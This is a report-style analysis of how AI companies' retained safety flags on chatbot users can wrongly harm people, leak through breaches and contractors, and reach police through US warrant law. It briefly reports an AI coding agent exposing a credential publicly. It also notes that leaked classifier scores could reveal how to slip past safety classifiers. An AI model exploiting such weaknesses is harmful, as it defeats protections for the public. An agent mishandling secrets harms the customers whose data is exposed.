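Meanwhile the police had obtained everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark but couldn't, because Google had cut off Mark's phone number and email address. Mark didn't learn that he had been under investigation until December, when a letter arrived. He sent the police report to Google with another appeal and lost again. He considered suing, but decided it wasn't worth an estimated $7,000.

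A father in Houston, Cassio, had almost the same experience in the same week. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either. Google told the Times that it stood by both decisions. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Hill, who wrote the story, later confirmed that neither man had recovered his account, though one had got some of his data back from the police.

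Google has reason to be strict. Abusers collect innocent family pictures as well as criminal ones, so the father's purpose doesn't make an image safe to circulate. The same software also finds children who nobody knew were being abused, and it may be right most of the time. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* describes its false-positive rate as "incredibly low", at least for matches with confirmed images, but gives no figure. These arguments support the scanning and perhaps the report to the police, but they don't explain why Google kept the ban after police had reviewed his whole account and found no crime.

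The case suggests that human review may not catch the classifier's mistakes. Reviewers looked at the same explicit photograph of a child that the software had flagged, without seeing the nurse's request. A reviewer reading one alarming chatbot conversation can also lack the context that would explain it.

Google has since started telling people more about why it suspended them, and on its child safety help page it promises up to two reviews of an appeal. These changes did little to help Jennifer Watkins, an Australian medical worker whose seven-year-old son had filmed his own bottom for a dare and uploaded the video to YouTube. Google rejected her appeals for more than a month and restored her account a day after a reporter asked about it.

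### How a label outlasts its reasons

Mark asked the Times to print only his first name because he feared for his reputation, even after the police had cleared him. Jon Callas of the EFF suspected that most people in Mark's position would never speak publicly. Stigma leads people to treat someone differently because of the label, regardless of the facts. It may help explain why so few false accusations are on record.

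Companies have little incentive to remove a flag. Google could face a scandal for restoring an abuser's account, but nearly all the harm of shutting out an innocent father would fall on him. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suggested to the Times that refusing service is easier for Google than deciding which family photographs are appropriate. A company that flags someone for violence has the same incentive to leave the flag in place, and it may be unable to re-examine the flag after deleting the text.

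A label can also affect how people interpret what they see next. After flagging Mark's photographs, Google reviewed his account and found a video from six months earlier that it also considered a problem, showing a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to the video, but thought it probably showed a happy morning with his wife and son. The reviewers might have judged it the same way without the earlier flag, but they would have had less reason to look at it.

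The invented example shows how badly a second flag can mislead. Suppose the company runs its classifier again a year later and looks only at people flagged both times. If the classifier's errors were random, it would flag about 100 harmless people twice, along with 81 of the planners, and precision would rise from 0.09% to 45%. But a toxicologist whose work triggered the first flag is likely to ask about the same subjects a year later. If the classifier flags half of the same 100,000 harmless people again, precision is only 0.16%. A reviewer who treats the earlier flag as independent evidence will therefore be far too suspicious of anyone whose job or illness keeps them asking about the same subject.

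A flagged person can also lose the service itself. Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, so he couldn't get the security codes he needed to sign in to accounts at other companies. Cassio was buying a house at the time, and when he asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address, the broker grew suspicious and stayed so until Cassio's estate agent vouched for him.

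Losing a chatbot account is usually less serious, because a banned user can go to a competitor. But Google can close a developer's other services over serious violations on its Gemini API, so that developer could lose much of what Mark lost. A ban also matters more to someone who depends on a particular model for work, or who relies on a chatbot for advice during an illness and loses their entire chat history.

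### Do people stop asking?

People whom no company has flagged may also be harmed, if they avoid certain questions because they expect someone to record what they ask. This would be welcome where it denied a would-be poisoner a source of help, but it could also deter people with good reasons to ask. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how extensively the agency was monitoring the internet.

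*Chilling Effects* (Penney 2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They received about 81 million views in the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell about 19% after the revelations, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

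An average can fall for many reasons, so Penney also estimated the trend before June 2013 and looked for a break in it. He found an immediate drop of more than 30%. Wars in Gaza had sharply increased traffic to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. With that article's data removed, the immediate drop was just under 25%.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. In the full data, readership kept growing after the drop at a similar rate. The trend changed from growth of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of about 26,000 only when Penney removed the figures for the Hamas article. Removing them is reasonable, but a conclusion about permanent fear shouldn't depend so much on one article.

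Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once. He compared the articles with other security-related pages and with Wikipedia's most popular ones, which helps, but the 48 articles were not a random sample. The Boston Marathon bombing had also taken place shortly before, in April 2013, so some of the fall in views may have been interest in terrorism returning to normal. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. He reads this as a sign of avoidance, but it looks fairly mild.

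Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, instead tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the revelations. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list, and about 50 were relatively neutral terms for comparison, according to Priceonomics. Raters judged how much trouble each term might cause. Searches fell for terms that users thought might get them in trouble with the US government, according to a later version of the paper quoted in The Intercept (2016). Americans didn't cut back on personally embarrassing searches, though people in other countries did. That pattern suggests that Americans were worried about their government in particular. A general loss of interest in sensitive subjects would explain it less well.

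Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the effect at only about 5% and notes that searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. Headlines announced that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which the statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. Google Trends gives only a term's relative popularity, so the researchers couldn't see how many people had changed their habits or whether anyone had gone without information they needed.

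In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 17% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat. People may say this because it sounds prudent. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar whom Penney quotes, points out that accepting such statements at face value lets anyone claim to have been silenced, but that it is often impossible to prove what someone would otherwise have said.

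All of this concerns a government and a sudden scandal. A company's retention policy frightens most people less, and few of them read it. So far there is little evidence of widespread self-censorship with chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of ChatGPT users, found that many discussed sensitive subjects with it despite clear reservations about its privacy. This is evidence against strong self-censorship, but the survey only reached people who had decided to use ChatGPT, and it couldn't count the questions they never asked it. Respondents also reported less sexual roleplay than studies of actual chatbot conversations suggest, so some may not have told the researchers everything. The EFF argues in a post about chatbot privacy that people would be afraid to seek help from chatbots without legal protection, but it offers no data.

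Few people knew in 2025 that a company might report their conversations to the police, but many more have heard since Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI could look for an effect by comparing how often its users raised violent thoughts or self-harm before and after February 2026, when it promised Canada that it would refer more cases. The comparison would have Penney's problem, because news of a school shooting changes what people ask about even if nobody is afraid of the records.

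## What happens if the records are stolen or leaked?

A wrongly flagged user can lose their account or be deterred from asking a question, even if the records never leave the company. A leak is harder to fix because nobody can take back a stolen copy. No leak of an AI provider's flagged records is publicly known, but ordinary chatbot conversations have leaked repeatedly, and so have other organisations' lists of suspects.

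### Harm to the people on file

An extortionist could profit from a flagged record because it links a person's name to incriminating words that the company itself has marked as dangerous. A novelist's questions about poison would seem harmless to an editor, but a spouse might show them to a judge in a custody dispute. A thief with thousands of records could use a language model to quickly find the people with the most to lose.

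A thief can use stolen records to extort the people described in them. In October 2020, someone who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, emailed patients individually and demanded about €200 in bitcoin to keep their notes private. People tell chatbots similar things. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues found that 82% of users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts.

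If a user's own government obtained the records, paying a ransom would not protect that user. Someone in an authoritarian country might trigger a flag by asking how to disable a surveillance camera or get into a blocked network. The security service could treat the flag as a foreign company's confirmation of what it already suspected. A name and the label "violent extremism" might be enough for that, even if the company had deleted the text of the question years ago.

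### Harm to the public

A leak could also endanger people who have never used a chatbot. Some flagged conversations contain dangerous answers, because the model replied before any system or reviewer objected. Someone who wants that kind of help now has to disguise the question to get past the safeguards. Stolen records would contain other people's successful and failed attempts, perhaps with the classifier's score for each. A thief could use those scores to work out where the classifier is weak.

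This harm is probably smaller than it sounds, at least for now. Most flagged people are harmless, so most of the records would involve novels, coursework and laboratory questions. Models also make mistakes, and a thief without expertise may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The cleverest evasions may be missing from the records because they avoided being flagged. A company that discovers the theft can also retrain its classifiers, which would make many of the recorded evasions useless. But it can't take back the leaked answers, and correct answers to dangerous questions stay dangerous for years.

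A leak can expose users and spread hazardous information, and a measure against one of these harms may do little about the other. Removing names from the records protects users but leaves the hazardous answers. Deleting the model's replies makes the records less useful to an attacker but leaves users' questions under their names. Deleting the records early reduces both harms.

### How the retention period sets the exposure

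The number of records at risk equals the number of new flags each day multiplied by the number of days the company keeps each record. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year, an invented figure, that someone copies the whole store. A record kept for *t* years then has a 1 − 0.98^*t* chance of being stolen before deletion.

| Retention period | Records in the store | Chance that a thief gets a given record | Average number stolen per year |
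|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30,000 | About 0.2% | 600 |
| 2 years | 730,000 | About 4% | 14,600 |
| 7 years | About 2.6 million | About 13% | About 51,000 |

The last column shows averages, but the losses are not spread evenly across years. A thief gets all the records in one year out of 50 and nothing in the other 49.

Anthropic keeps text for up to two years and scores for up to seven, so the novelist's conversation would face the 4% risk and its score would face the 13% risk. A company with the same limits and 1,000 flags a day would eventually hold about 1.8 million scores with no text to check them against.

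The model is crude, and much of what it leaves out would raise the risk. It assumes there is only one copy of the records. If a backup and a contractor also held copies, each with its own 2% yearly risk, the chance of exposure over two years would rise from 4% to 11%. The model also assumes the thief copies everything once and leaves. Even if the company deleted every record after 30 days, an intruder who stayed for four months could take the 30,000 records already there and 120,000 new ones. The yearly chance would probably also rise above 2% as the store grew, because a larger store is a more attractive target.

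Other omissions make the model overstate the harm. An intruder in a company's network may never reach the flagged records, and if the files are encrypted, a thief may be unable to read them without the keys. The model also counts records rather than people, and one toxicologist might account for dozens of records.

### What has leaked so far

Some of the biggest exposures happened without a break-in. In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database held a large volume of chat history, and anyone who reached it could take full control.

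In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files in open storage belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. They included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though Cybernews could not confirm that anyone malicious had opened the files (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats*, 2026). The files also included business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Nobody has publicly identified safety scores or reviewers' notes among the files, but that many raw chat logs probably include conversations that a classifier would flag.

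Users have also published conversations without meaning to. In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI withdrew the option. Shared Claude conversations also appeared in search results in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports at least 200, while Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, reports thousands, including medical records. Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

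Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 shared conversations with xAI's Grok, and that in some of them the chatbot had explained how to make illegal drugs or a bomb. These conversations came from the users' own links and carried no flags, but they show on a small scale how a leak of flagged records could endanger the public by exposing such instructions.

Attackers can also reach user data through a company's contractors. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics to OpenAI, and exported identifying details of some API customers and a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI stated that the breach exposed no chats, API requests, passwords or payment details, which would mean that no flagged conversations leaked.

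The theft that autumn from a customer-service contractor for Discord, a chat platform, is more instructive. Discord estimated that it may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. The theft involved no chatbot flags, but an AI provider that asks banned users to prove who they are would be building the same kind of file, made up largely of documents from people who thought the company had made a mistake.

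A breach can expose users' data at a company they have never heard of. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, had two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group took billing information and credentials in the first, and that intruders reached development machines and datasets in the second. Notion, a workplace software company, had sent some of its customers' requests to Fireworks, and *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed some Notion AI chats. Neither company has reported losing flagged records. If the novelist's writing app worked the same way, the novelist would have had no reason to know that a third company held the manuscript.

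Together AI leaked prompts that it had set aside for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how one of the company's AI coding agents put a credential into a public code repository, and an outsider used it to download the samples. The outsider then tested passwords and keys found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The samples were ordinary traffic from a few days in June and July, but a company that keeps flagged conversations to improve its classifiers would need to make a similar separate copy.

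### The Dragos experiment

Most of these cases came to light because a company or a researcher happened to notice, but the security firm Dragos searched for them deliberately. Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the firm sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials for empty accounts. If anyone used a link or credential, Dragos knew which prompt they had read.

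Attackers had broken into three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly have those too.

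Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention setting. HD Moore, Dragos's head of research, wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes the same weakness on one of the company's servers, where an intruder that November could have watched requests as the model processed them, including those in confidential mode. Deletion can protect a user's past requests, but not the ones they send while an intruder is watching.

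OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes the company's response to such incidents. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, dropped three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which it reaches particular models. Some of those removals were precautionary. The findings concern companies that host models for others, so they are weak evidence about how well OpenAI, Anthropic or Google protects its own records.

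Of the records involved in these incidents, the most similar to records of flagged users were security logs at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from customers' requests, saved them in the logs and opened some of them, even when the request was marked for zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has deleted the addresses and, apart from the opened links, found no sign of prompts or replies reaching outsiders. There was no known theft, but MiniMax had kept a security record of material from conversations that its customers had reason to think nobody was storing.

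The lack of any known leak of flagged records is therefore only mildly reassuring. The large providers may well guard them better than DeepSeek guarded its chat logs. But they might also fail to notice a theft, as the three hosting companies did. A company that announces the loss of "chat history" doesn't have to say whether a safety score was attached.

### Contractors and employees

Anyone with permission to read conversations can leak them without breaking in. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing what they write.

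The contractors don't see usernames. They can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes covers past conversations and where the person may live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI says its filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Anthropic told reporters that it also has people review chats from users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about this kind of review, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

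The amount of personal information contractors can see varies between companies and projects. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what its contractors see, but lets them see some personal information when they work on personalising its AI.

Project Lily was meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, and there is no evidence that its contractors handled flagged records. Safety reviewers are probably fewer and, given the access controls at Microsoft and Anthropic, more closely supervised. But they also need more information. A filter that deletes names and places would remove details a reviewer needs to judge whether a threat is aimed at a real person, and a company can't refer a user to the police unless it can identify them.

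A single dishonest employee with that access can do a lot of harm. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors accused him and a colleague of looking up the private account details of users, including critics of the Saudi government, and said the colleague had gone through more than 6,000 accounts. Targets would be easier to find in a store of flagged conversations, which would already be sorted by subject, than among Twitter's millions of ordinary users.

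### Lists of suspects that leaked

Governments and banks have kept lists of suspicious people for much longer than AI companies have, and some of the most sensitive lists have leaked. The US no-fly list names people the government bars from boarding aircraft because it suspects they are threats. In January 2023, a Swiss hacker known as maia arson crimew found a copy on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline, the Daily Dot reported. The file had more than 1.5 million entries with names and dates of birth, but it covered fewer people because many entries were aliases.

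World-Check, a commercial database, has leaked twice. Banks use it to screen customers for links to crime, terrorism or corruption. In 2016 the security researcher Chris Vickery found a two-year-old copy, with 2.2 million entries, exposed on the internet. In 2024 hackers announced that they had stolen 5.3 million entries. The London Stock Exchange Group, which owns World-Check, told TechCrunch that the hackers had taken the copy from another company's system.

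In all three cases, the leaked copy came from an organisation that had received the list, and the compiler's own systems may have been secure. A London police list of suspected gang members leaked in much the same way. Airlines and banks need a copy of a list to screen people against it, so these lists are designed to be shared, and each recipient is another place they can leak from.

Flagged records have not spread that far. Most stay with the provider, apart from referrals, child-safety reports and any records held by contractors. That could change if AI companies began sharing ban lists to stop dangerous users from moving to a competitor, an idea with obvious appeal after Tumbler Ridge. If five companies each held the combined list, and each had the 2% yearly risk from the invented example, the chance of a leak each year would be almost 10%.

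Leaked copies also go out of date. The no-fly file on CommuteAir's server dated from 2019, so anyone the government had removed from the list since then was still on the copy that leaked in 2023. Similarly, when an AI provider overturns a flag, the flag stays on every copy it has shared until that copy is updated, and the provider can't update a stolen one.

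## When can police, courts and litigants obtain the records?

US law gives police several ways to demand flagged records from the company. A subpoena, which a prosecutor can usually issue without asking a judge, is enough to get the novelist's name and payment details, but police normally need a warrant to read the novelist's questions about poison. People in civil lawsuits can also get chatbot records, and the largest disclosures that courts have ordered so far came from a dispute over newspaper articles.

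### Subpoena, court order and warrant

The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what companies may disclose about the communications they hold for other people. It distinguishes the content of a communication from other records about the customer, and police must meet a higher legal standard to get content.

| Demand | Who approves it | What police must show | What they can get from a chatbot provider |
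|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or agency | That the records are relevant to an investigation | Name, contact and payment details, session times, IP addresses |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting the records are relevant and material | Other records about the account, but no content |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, replies and uploaded files |

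As written, the Act lets the government obtain some older content without a warrant. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that this was unconstitutional for emails, and big technology companies now generally insist on a warrant for content. OpenAI (2026) does so in its policy on government requests. In its own policy, xAI asks for appropriate process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but doesn't specify which one it requires for content.

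OpenAI also promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason, such as an emergency. The novelist might therefore learn that the police were interested in a conversation before learning that OpenAI had flagged it. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI can disclose data without a legal order. The police have to explain why they don't have time to get one, and OpenAI decides whether to accept their explanation.

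Congress wrote the Act decades before chatbots existed, so lawyers have had to argue that it covers them. Riana Pfefferkorn does so in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* by comparing chatbot use to web browsing. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that data passing between a person's browser and a company's server is an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and the text people type into web forms as content. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts are content too, as are replies, because they reveal what the prompt was about. Federal agents seem to agree, since they cited the Act when they sought a ChatGPT user's data in 2025, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may just have reused a template.

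A recent ruling has made this less certain. On 3 December 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She was deciding whether to keep the shooter's chats sealed, and OpenAI had the burden of persuading her. She did not hold that the Act doesn't cover chatbots. If higher courts did hold that, the Constitution would still limit police, but private litigants could obtain chats more easily. Courts have generally read the Act as forbidding providers to hand over message content in response to a civil subpoena, and chatbot users would lose that protection.

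### Is a safety score content?

No court appears to have decided whether police need a warrant to obtain a safety score. The answer matters most for Anthropic's users, because Anthropic can keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation.

The companies' own definitions don't make clear whether a score counts as content. OpenAI defines content as the text and files that go into or come out of its services, and lists names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as examples of non-content data. Anthropic's definitions are similar. A score is neither a prompt nor a reply, and it isn't basic account information. The company's lawyers would have to choose a category when the first subpoena for scores arrived, and the user might never hear about the choice.

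The argument for requiring a warrant comes from the Act's definition of content, which includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A label such as "chemical weapons" on the novelist's conversation is information about its substance. If police could get the label with a subpoena or a court order, they could learn roughly what someone had asked without meeting the standard for reading the conversation.

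The opposing argument is that the user never wrote, sent or saw the score. The company generated it for its own purposes, much as a bank might rate a customer's transactions for fraud. The score would then be a record about a customer, for which the Act requires no warrant.

Whether a score counts as content may depend on its type. A label on a single conversation reveals what the conversation was about, so the case for treating it as content is fairly strong. A number that rates a whole account, like Microsoft's, is closer to a business record. Reviewers' notes that quote or summarise a chat should be the easiest to classify as content.

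If a court did treat scores as business records, police could obtain the novelist's score without a warrant. They could then apply for a warrant to get the text of the conversation, citing the score as evidence that the provider considered it dangerous, and the judge might not know how rarely such flags are right.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

In addition to the statute, police must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. It normally requires a warrant when police intrude on something a person reasonably expects to stay private. In the 1970s the Supreme Court created a large exception, the third-party doctrine. It held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in what they voluntarily hand to someone else, including their cheques and deposit slips at a bank and the numbers they dial on a telephone. Applied literally to the internet,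 the doctrine would leave almost everything on a company's servers without Fourth Amendment protection.

The Court first limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records showing which mobile phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting at least seven days of those records was a search, because they revealed so much about a person's life and because people don't really choose to share them, since a phone creates them just by being on. But the Court called its decision narrow and kept the doctrine for other records.

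The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. Someone had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous location data for 19 phones within 150 metres of the credit union. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine of those phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

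By six votes to three, the Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements by switching on Google's Location History. The Court reasoned that the Fourth Amendment, where it applies, protects even small amounts of information. It also said that Chatrie hadn't shared his movements in the normal sense of wanting Google to see or use them, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

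The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. A warrant needs probable cause and has to describe the search precisely, and the Court sent those questions back to the appeals court for each of the three stages. It also didn't decide whether prosecutors can use the evidence if the warrant was invalid. The good-faith exception lets courts admit evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant later found defective. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie, leaving his conviction in place even though he won the privacy argument.

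### Does Chatrie protect chat logs?

The opinion never mentions AI. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Eduardo Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) warn lawyers against treating the opinion as a ruling on chat logs, because it rests on people's privacy in their physical movements. They would combine it with *Warshak*, which protected the content of emails but binds only courts in one part of the country.

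Defence lawyers are more confident. *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), argues that prompts reveal as much about a person's private life as search queries and deserve the same protection. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) draws a two-part test from the court's opinion, based on how sensitive the data is and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to have and use it.

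Chats fit the first part well. The second part is harder because a user wants the company's system to read the prompt and reply. A prosecutor could argue that this is sharing in the fullest sense. The user's lawyer could answer that people also want Gmail to process their emails, yet the Court listed emails, along with documents, photographs and calendars, among the private materials that users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. The lawyer's argument seems better, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash isn't inviting the company's staff to read the question.

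As Fallon notes, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Colorado's Supreme Court had earlier reached the opposite result under its own state constitution. Both rulings came before *Chatrie*, which gives defendants in Pennsylvania a good reason to raise the issue again. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal ruling, as of May, on whether users have a protected interest in their chatbot histories.

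In August, OpenAI defended itself against a privacy lawsuit by arguing that the user had consented to terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Prosecutors could quote OpenAI's brief to argue that users give up their privacy when they type prompts.

Safety scores have a weaker claim to protection than chats under *Chatrie*. The Court stressed that people consult and edit their Location History like a personal journal, and users don't consult their safety scores. A label that reveals a conversation's subject is still sensitive, but the user's claim to own it is much weaker than the claim to own the words.

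The ruling may not change much day to day for chat text, since providers such as OpenAI already insist on warrants. It could have a larger effect on what those warrants may cover.

### The first known reverse prompt warrant

A reverse prompt warrant describes a prompt and orders the provider to identify who typed it, whereas an ordinary warrant names a suspect or an account. The first known example was a federal warrant to OpenAI in September 2025, which a court in Maine unsealed that autumn.

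Department of Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, but they knew only an online username. The administrator told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and its replies. In one prompt, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant to OpenAI described the user by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies. It required OpenAI to provide names, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying data for April 2025. OpenAI complied by providing a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

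The prompt had nothing to do with the crime, and there was no reason for a classifier to flag it. The investigators succeeded because OpenAI stored ordinary conversations and could search them.

Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited because the agent already had strong evidence against one person, and anyone else was very unlikely to have typed the same prompt and received the same long replies. She objects to the warrants that may follow. A warrant for everyone who searched for a street address might find an arsonist, but it would also find party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. Police would examine all of them without a reason to suspect any one of them.

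Pfefferkorn is also worried about the number of warrants. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. They eventually made up over a quarter of all its US warrants. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies should learn from Google's experience before they start complying with similar warrants. OpenAI has grounds to refuse them because its policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", but it could change that policy, and a judge could order it to comply anyway.

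The case for reverse warrants is that some serious crimes leave no other lead. If someone died of a rare poison, detectives would want to know whether anybody nearby had asked a chatbot about it the week before. Police can already search the property of people they don't suspect if they have probable cause to expect evidence there, and a well-drafted reverse warrant might meet the same test. The company could withhold names until a judge had approved a short list. In the Virginia robbery, the police learned three names out of 19.

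Justice Jackson, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that the police in that example had at first asked for further data and account information on all 19 phones. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted, and nothing in the warrant would have stopped them from getting everything they asked for. She would have ruled the second and third stages unconstitutional because no judge supervised the officers' choices.

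### Why a sorted store invites broader requests

Police searching billions of ordinary chats for everyone who asked about poisoning would have to guess the words those people used. A search for "poison" might miss the novelist, and it would return thousands of people asking about food poisoning. The company could object that the search was enormous and the results mostly useless.

A store of flagged records removes much of that difficulty, because the classifier has already sorted the conversations by type of danger and linked them to accounts. The company might need only a few minutes to answer a request for every account in Ohio with a chemical-weapons flag between March and May, and it could hardly claim that it couldn't find them. Police could look back as far as the retention period allowed, which could be seven years for Anthropic's scores.

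The label also makes the request seem better justified than it is, because a judge may assume that people whom a provider has flagged for violence are likely to be violent. In the invented example earlier in this report, reviewers upheld flags on about 1,072 people, of whom 72 were planning an attack. A warrant for that list would give police the records of about 14 harmless people for every planner. If the warrant also covered flags that reviewers had rejected, the ratio would be more than 1,000 to one.

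*Chatrie* left open which standard such a warrant must meet. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a strict one that would require probable cause against everyone in the group, which police could almost never show for a list of flagged users. During oral argument, Justice Kavanaugh suggested a looser standard that would require only that each person was likely to provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. Even that should rule out a request for everyone with a particular flag, because it would include people like the novelist, whose plot isn't evidence of a crime. A request limited to users who asked about one unusual poison, in one town, in the week before a death would have a much better chance.

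Storing flagged records separately has one advantage for privacy. If police were going to search anyway, searching only the flagged records would expose fewer people than searching everyone's chats. But this helps only if police stop there, and finding nothing in the flagged records would give them a reason to ask for the rest.

According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, all the demands on AI companies that had become public by July 2026 targeted particular people. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants were unconstitutional general warrants, which let officers search without a specific target. Users can also invoke free speech. Colorado's Supreme Court required "scrupulous exactitude" in warrants for search histories because people express themselves through what they look up. People express much more in a conversation than in a search.

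### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI are still few but have grown quickly. OpenAI reports on its transparency page that it received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024, 75 in the second half of 2025, and 146 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half.

| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
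|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content and non-content requests to OpenAI both rose about elevenfold in 18 months. Some of the increase must come from user growth, and some from police learning that they can request records. The number of requests is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI voluntarily sends more than a hundred times as many child-safety reports.

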